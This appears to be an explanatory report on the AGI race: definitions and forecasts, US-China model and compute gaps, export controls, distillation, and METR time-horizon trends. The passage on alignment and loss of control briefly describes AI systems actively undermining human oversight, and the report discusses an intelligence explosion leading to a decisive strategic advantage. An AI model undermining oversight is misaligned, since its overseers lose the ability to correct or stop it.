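# The race to artificial general intelligence between companies and countries, and what its arrival within a few years would imply

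## What do AGI and an AGI race mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Several companies say they intend to build it. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek among them. Governments are interested too, above all those of the United States and China, and people in industry and politics commonly describe the effort as a race. Experts do not agree on what would count as AGI, and "race" covers at least three kinds of competition, which reward quite different behavior.

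### Definitions and dates

The loosest common definition of AGI is roughly the one used in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Washington think tank's study of US–China competition, which takes AGI to mean systems that reach human performance on a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter has a stricter definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute's survey report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is stricter still. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

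Suppose a company releases a model that writes software, drafts contracts and analyzes accounts about as well as an average practitioner, but cannot keep track of any project longer than a week. It plausibly meets the CNAS definition. It fails OpenAI's, because it is not highly autonomous and does not outperform people. It falls far short of the forecasters' standard, under which failure in a single occupation is disqualifying. However, OpenAI's definition does not exempt physical work, so a strict reader could also require capable robots, which the forecasters do not.

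The date people give for AGI depends partly on how they define it. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the year at 2050 if that happens. According to Third Way's *What is the artificial intelligence singularity*, the economist Tyler Cowen thinks that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, already qualified. Definitions can't explain all of this 25-year gap, since different people are answering.

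Comparing forecasts from a single source shows the effect of the definition somewhat more clearly. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was at one point October 2027, while the forecast for the first "general" system was July 2032, almost five years later. Even a detailed definition can test for the wrong abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, argues that the Metaculus definition of AGI is both too strict and too lax. It requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of the field, but doesn't test for long independent work or new scientific insight, so a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

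The widest gap comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys published AI researchers. It asks when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. In answers from December 2024, researchers saw a 50% chance by 2042 for every task and by 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

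This gap is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the occupation date should come no later than the task date. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, and that definitions and question wording may both contribute. Some of those 56 years therefore probably reflect how people react to a question rather than what they expect of machines. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that the earlier task dates get far more coverage than the occupation dates.

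Some researchers have replaced the single threshold with a scale. METR describes five levels that a Google DeepMind team proposed in 2023, from "Emerging", comparable to an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Others define AGI by its economic results. METR cites a definition, reportedly agreed between Microsoft and OpenAI, of $100 billion in profits, and another from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, of 10% growth in the world economy. These economic tests would presumably be met later than tests of ability, because customers have to adopt a system before it earns anything.

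A more careful definition of AGI is unlikely to end the argument. AI models have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field, told IEEE Spectrum, "We're building alien beings." Because of these differences, even someone who accepts the definition "matches humans at most tasks" still has to choose which tasks and which humans, a difficulty the magazine's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes.

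### Superintelligence, and "Super Intelligence"

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that goes beyond AGI and far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 29, 2026, the word has also had a second, official meaning in the United States, which is easy to confuse with the first.

On that day President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so it presumably covers a shop's product-recommendation system. The definition may change, since the President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), though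 only Congress can alter the statute.

Members of Congress have kept the older meaning. Representative Greg Casar's House bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", introduced five days before the order, covers AI that outdoes people at most kinds of thinking, as well as AI that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. So a US official who talks of winning in super intelligence may only mean AI in general.

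### Compute, the frontier and control

Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, through a vast number of arithmetic operations. Legislators like to count these operations because a count is easier to check than a model's capabilities. The House bill would generally treat a system as "advanced" if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations.

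A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, but someone has to decide how near a model must be to count. Under a voluntary US scheme, two security agencies and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark for this, and the National Security Agency will use it to classify new models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A company's lead is how far ahead it is of the next competitor, in months of progress or in capability. Leads are harder to keep when developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run.

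Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. A badly aligned system is a nuisance or a hazard, but its operators still control it if they can switch it off. METR describes loss of control as a range, from people passively giving up oversight to AI systems actively undermining it.

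### Where the idea came from

The argument behind much of the urgency about AGI dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

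The present name for Good's loop is recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, a survey study from Anthropic, describe it as the possibility that future models "build their own successors". Good's reasoning shows how the loop could start. It doesn't show that it would run fast. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research also needs compute, which cleverness alone does not supply. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, treats this as one of the largest blanks in his own picture of the future: the loop could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical", and he doubts that anyone knows which. Researchers are still working on Good's question. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) has his paper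 alongside a working paper from September 2026 entitled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

The term "AGI" had a military connection early on. METR traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

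Three of today's frontier developers were founded partly in response to one another. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a non-profit at the end of 2015, in part because Altman and Musk did not want Google to get to AGI alone. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing under certain conditions. A year later, in *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever explained a new legal structure designed to raise more capital. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after disagreements over the company's direction, including how it handled safety. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each believed that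 AGI was coming anyway and that more careful people should build it, and each new company added a competitor to the field.

Talk of a race spread to governments after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American technologists and policymakers have since claimed that the United States and China are locked in an escalating race to AGI, a story that The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls "powerful, yet misleading". Both American parties talk of leadership in AI. Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, wrote that it was "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI". Ten months later the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, with an order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, that places America "in a race for global technology dominance".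 Neither phrase mentions AGI, and a race in AI is a different claim from a race to AGI, but political speech mixes the two. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that AGI has moved "from speculation to the centre of political debate".

### Three kinds of race

In a patent race, the first to invent wins the prize and the law excludes everyone else, so a laboratory that finishes a week late gets nothing for its money. If the prize is worth *V* and a competitor's chance of finishing first is *p*, its expected profit is *pV* minus its costs, so it has reason to pay for every month it can save.

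The race to AGI would resemble a patent race only if there were a recognizable moment when somebody had AGI, and if something then shut out the runner-up as a patent does. No law stops the runner-up from finishing its own AGI. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If this process ran fast enough, a lead of a few months could widen until nobody could catch up. In the extreme, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to overcome all opposition. If the process ran slowly, the runner-up would arrive a little later.

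Political comparisons tend to assume a clear finish. Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the Manhattan Project and Apollo when he launched the Genesis Mission, ExecutiveGov reports. Those projects had endpoints that people could observe, a bomb exploding and astronauts landing on the moon. CNAS acknowledges that AGI might not arrive as a discrete or observable event, and the disagreement over definitions also suggests this. The think tank argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a competitive cost, before gaining any wealth or power. A patent holder may also have to build a business first, but the law keeps rivals away in the meantime, and a state with AGI would not have that protection.

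In an arms race, by contrast, each side builds because the other does. What matters is their relative position, and there need be no finish line. For the pursuit of AGI to be an arms race, falling behind would have to be dangerous because a rival could use its systems for war, cyberattack or coercion. Each side would also have to believe that the other was building AGI and would continue regardless. Even a mistaken belief could drive such a race. If The Wire China is right that American companies are racing and China is not, Washington could still arm against China and give it a reason to start. One way to tell an arms race from a patent race is to consider what happens when a rival credibly drops out. In a pure arms race, the remaining side loses its main reason to build, whereas in a patent race the prize is still there and easier to win.

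A contest for economic adoption has no finish line either, but fear does not drive it. Countries and companies gain according to how widely and how well they use the technology, and they can all gain at once. Competition over AGI would take this form if competitors had comparable systems within months but took years to put them to work. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the gap is shorter than ten years and a 25% chance that it is shorter than three. These are one writer's guesses, made with a precedent in mind. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. With a gap that long, a six-month lead at the frontier seems less important than training staff and rewriting regulations.

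Alexander allows that AI might become so good at organizing its own adoption that the gap closes quickly, in which case a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

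## Who is competing, and how far apart are they?

In December 2026, the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones. The leading American companies are much closer to one another than that. The two countries are much further apart in chips than in models, and much of the argument about US policy is about why the two gaps differ.

### The companies

The American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply to use Mythos. OpenAI's newest flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, and it offers a cheaper related model called Sol. Google has Gemini 4 Neon.

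Which of these models is best depends on the test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Fable 5.2 ranked first in late November with 65 points on the "Intelligence Index", which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives Neon 61 points and third place. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point win over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Companies choose which results to publish, so these announcements are better evidence that the three are close than that any one is ahead.

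The Chinese competitors include technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. The phone maker Xiaomi has joined them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points. Most of these companies publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, but Alibaba has kept its new Qwen 4 closed.

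They also compete on price. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September with open weights and a license that allows commercial use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) gives its off-peak price as $0.60 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $40. DeepSeek may also be preparing a stronger model. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix, reports one developer's private test of 50 tasks. DeepSeek's Pro model went from passing 24 of them to passing 32 in November, apparently because the company was trying out V4.1 Pro, which it had not announced.

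Europe's main entrant is Mistral, in France. Its Medium 3 model scored about 135 in May 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April and DeepSeek's V3 had scored 136.5 in March, so Mistral was behind the Chinese companies as well as the American ones.

### The gap in capability

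Epoch's index has one of the longer records of the gap between American and Chinese models. Every model at its frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Individual models rarely stay in first place for long. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, Epoch AI finds. The lead may not have changed companies each time, because a company can replace its own leading model with a better one.

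Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. If the best open-weight models this year have mostly been Chinese, as the best one in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was, then China's average lag in 2026 can't have been much more than four months, which is shorter than its average lag since 2023.

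Other sources make the gap look even smaller. In April 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind US models in performance in June, a record low, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). But in November, Kimi scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below Fable's 65.

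The 6% and 28% gaps were measured five months apart on different tests, so they can't be compared directly. The size of the gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. If most questions are easy enough for both models, they will have similar scores even when one of them is much better at the hard questions. Artificial Analysis also changed its method in the autumn, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the benchmarks it added, including one for how often a model makes things up, according to Tom's Hardware.

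Months are easier to compare than percentages, but they have problems too. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now from how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present position. People often confuse the two. Nearly all published figures measure the first, because the second requires a forecast.

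Even the backward-looking figure for the lag is rough. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in December 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, so V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. American models had passed the bottom of that range by January 2025 and did not pass the top until July, so V3.2's true lag could have been anything from under five months to ten or more.

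Comparing release dates understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there are signs that Chinese companies rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months, the writer's personal estimate, to Epoch's seven-month figure.

Most of the careful estimates of the gap are still fairly close together. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Epoch put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware, which expects the gap to grow to up to nine months as new restrictions take effect. Kyle Chan said "several months or more" in written testimony to a House committee on China. The gap in late 2026 seems to be about half a year, probably somewhat more than in the summer.

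Even so, many people still think China has caught up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she thinks they are still reacting to the shock of January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. She argues that they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities.

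### The gap in compute and money

Estimates of the compute gap range from about 5:1 to 25:1, mostly because people are counting different things. Anthropic is a source for two of them, and it has an interest in the answer because it competes with Chinese companies and lobbies for tighter export controls, which it argued for in *2028* (2026). The independent figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

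| What is compared | US advantage | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US and Chinese AI companies, counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad | about 16 to 1 | IFP, reported by ChinaTalk |
| The US and China's AI sector, if Washington tightens its restrictions | about 11 to 1 | a study cited by Anthropic |
| The two countries as a whole | about 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project |
| Nvidia's chip output and Huawei's, 2026 | about 25 to 1 | an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic |

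Anthropic's estimate of 11 to 1 is lower than IFP's 16 to 1, so Anthropic's interest has not obviously inflated it. The Huawei comparison is easier to misread because it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent, which they depend on.

Huawei is also far behind Nvidia chip for chip. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform two quadrillion operations a second at low precision, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to specifications in Tom's Hardware. The gap is smaller in memory, where Rubin has twice as much, and smaller still in how fast chips exchange data. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, but then it has to manufacture many more.

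Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each one adds a little over three months. On the same scale, an 11-fold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months, and a fivefold advantage about seven and a half.

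A compute ratio of 16 to 1 implies that China should be about twice as far behind as it is, which needs explaining, while a ratio of 5 to 1 implies a lag close to the actual one. The AI Futures Project, which uses the lower ratio, expects a lag of three to six months and notes that both countries' chips are split among many companies and non-AI uses.

Chinese companies have less compute than American ones partly because they spend less on it. They spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025, according to public reports cited by the AI Futures Project, which also tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. If both figures are right, lower spending reduces what Chinese companies can buy by a factor of four and the controls reduce it by a further factor of 1.6, which would make capital the bigger constraint. But the two are hard to separate,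 because a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise money for them.

American and Chinese AI companies are further apart in revenue than in spending. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because it is difficult to charge for a model that anyone can download. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice that many every week. Chan testified that limited capital, along with chip controls, constrains Chinese developers, particularly the startups.

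### How the export controls work

American companies can generally trade with Chinese AI companies, but they need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to export certain goods. Since October 2022, BIS has required one for advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. Some of the rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because most advanced chips are made in Asia.

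The equipment controls are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuit patterns, and China has no access to the machines. Its chipmakers rely on older deep ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic wants Washington to close the gaps in the rules on selling and servicing them. China also can't yet make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, at scale.

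For years the export controls had a large loophole, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, with data centers there selling computing time to China. By May 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic.

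The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. A replacement came into force a year and a half after that, on November 19, 2026.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, very few by the standards of frontier training. Operators can't avoid the limit by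 splitting the work, because linked data centers count as one.

The rule adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It can also apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data center in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese customer, the operator needs authorization for the change of use.

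The interim final rule also relaxes some restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The firm also calls some of the bureau's legal claims contestable. National Law Review's commentary criticizes one of them, the claim that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Many of the companies doing so probably did not think they were breaking the law.

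China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised a response. Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which also targets cloud access, in January 2026, and by May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than reinforcement learning, the method American companies now rely on, in which a model repeatedly tries to solve a problem and learns from its successes. American companies use more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

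Distillation clearly works. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The dispute is over Chinese companies that use false accounts to collect answers from American companies' models, not over companies distilling their own. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had taken more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

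How much distillation helps Chinese developers is uncertain. IFP estimates that China's shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which would account for the gap Epoch observes. The calculation relies partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, and ChinaTalk describes the evidence as useful but scarce. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft separately estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

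ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Distillation is one way to draft. Companies a few months behind can also copy methods that others have proved, buy training data after the price has dropped, and read what American researchers publish. If that is right, blocking distillation would slow Chinese developers but leave them some of the advantage of being second.

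A rival explanation is that Chinese companies have learned to do more with fewer chips. They have found some important efficiencies, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. But efficiency is probably not the full explanation, because American companies can also adopt published techniques, and with more compute they can run more experiments to find new ones.

American companies have begun to block distillers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, and try to detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

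These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defenses. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Programming ability is especially hard to protect. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every step, and a competitor can train on those steps even without seeing the model's hidden reasoning.

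### Do the controls widen the gap?

Supporters of the export controls point out that China's developers complain about them. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, and Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a Chinese AI leader describes his colleagues as experts at getting the most out of a few chips. He thinks they are too risk-averse to define the next paradigm, a weakness that more chips might not fix.

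The controls have also had gaps, so their effects since 2022 are little guide to what strict controls would do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that US officials repeatedly took months to act on warnings, but concluded that the controls had still substantially slowed China. It argued that they constrain a whole industry more than a single training run. A determined company can usually gather enough chips to train one good model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. Smuggling has also helped Chinese companies get chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China.

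The main objection to the export controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, which is slow and expensive work that a company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would have less reason to do. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an independent analysis for Epoch, found that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on a range of measures but still faces major bottlenecks.

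Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. That is true, but the controls may still have added to that effort. They could easily hold back Chinese AI companies for several years and then leave Huawei a stronger competitor. In the analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, so any such benefit to Huawei would have to come after 2027. That forecast is based on company roadmaps, which can change.

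The November rule should provide better evidence than the earlier ones because it closes the route that several of the largest Chinese developers were using. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has already delayed its releases for lack of chips, and Bloomberg has reported spare computing capacity in Asian data centers that used to serve Chinese customers. Data centers with existing Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. The rule's effect on new models will take longer to appear and will be hard to separate from the effect of the defenses against distillation that American companies tightened in the same few months.

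## Could AGI arrive within a few years?

The case for AGI arriving within a few years is that AI models can do longer and longer tasks, keep doing well on tests designed to be too hard for them, and have started to speed up the research that leads to better models. If these trends continue, by about 2030 models could handle projects that take a person a year, and many people would call that AGI. The evidence is strong for work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but much weaker for work that requires judgment, and nobody knows how far success at checkable work will carry over to other work.

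### How METR measures progress

The most widely cited evidence is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and generally takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

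On this curve, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* measures how quickly they fall as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a task a quarter as long as the horizon has odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of success.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on an early version of the test. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

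| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that affected some of them, but the trend is still clear. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, a little over four months.

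### Extrapolating the trend

Suppose Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added it to the chart. Seven doublings would raise it to 2,048 hours, about one working year. A model would reach that horizon in September 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in June 2030 if each takes seven.

These dates apply if succeeding half the time is good enough. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about four hours, as the technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is two doublings short of its horizon at a 50% success rate, so requiring 80% moves the dates to May 2029 and August 2031.

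The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has run short of tasks that models fail, which it needs as well as tasks they pass. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other 26 times are estimates. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66. At a four-month doubling time, going from five hours to 66 would take 15 months.

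The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed.

There is also reason to expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The reasoning is presumably that developers got a one-time gain from moving compute into a neglected method. American companies now reportedly use more than half of their compute on such methods, so they can't double that share again.

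If that argument is right, the slowdown is due about now, but it hasn't clearly shown up. METR updated its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

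### Hard tests and the Riemann hypothesis

METR's shortage of hard tasks is an example of saturation, which occurs when models do so well on a benchmark that their scores no longer show which is better. Saturation happens quickly. During 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Models have since surpassed both scores.

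Saturated benchmarks are weak evidence that AGI is near. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension and were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. The answers to benchmark questions can also leak into a model's training data. Open problems in mathematics are a better test in this respect because their answers aren't yet known.

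On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel can check that each step of a proof follows from the axioms.

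A Lean proof can still mislead people if it proves a slightly different statement, relies on an extra assumption or exploits a bug in the kernel. Checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, already defined it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to the Hong Kong report *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026). Several independently written kernels also accepted the proof, and they are unlikely to all have the same bug.

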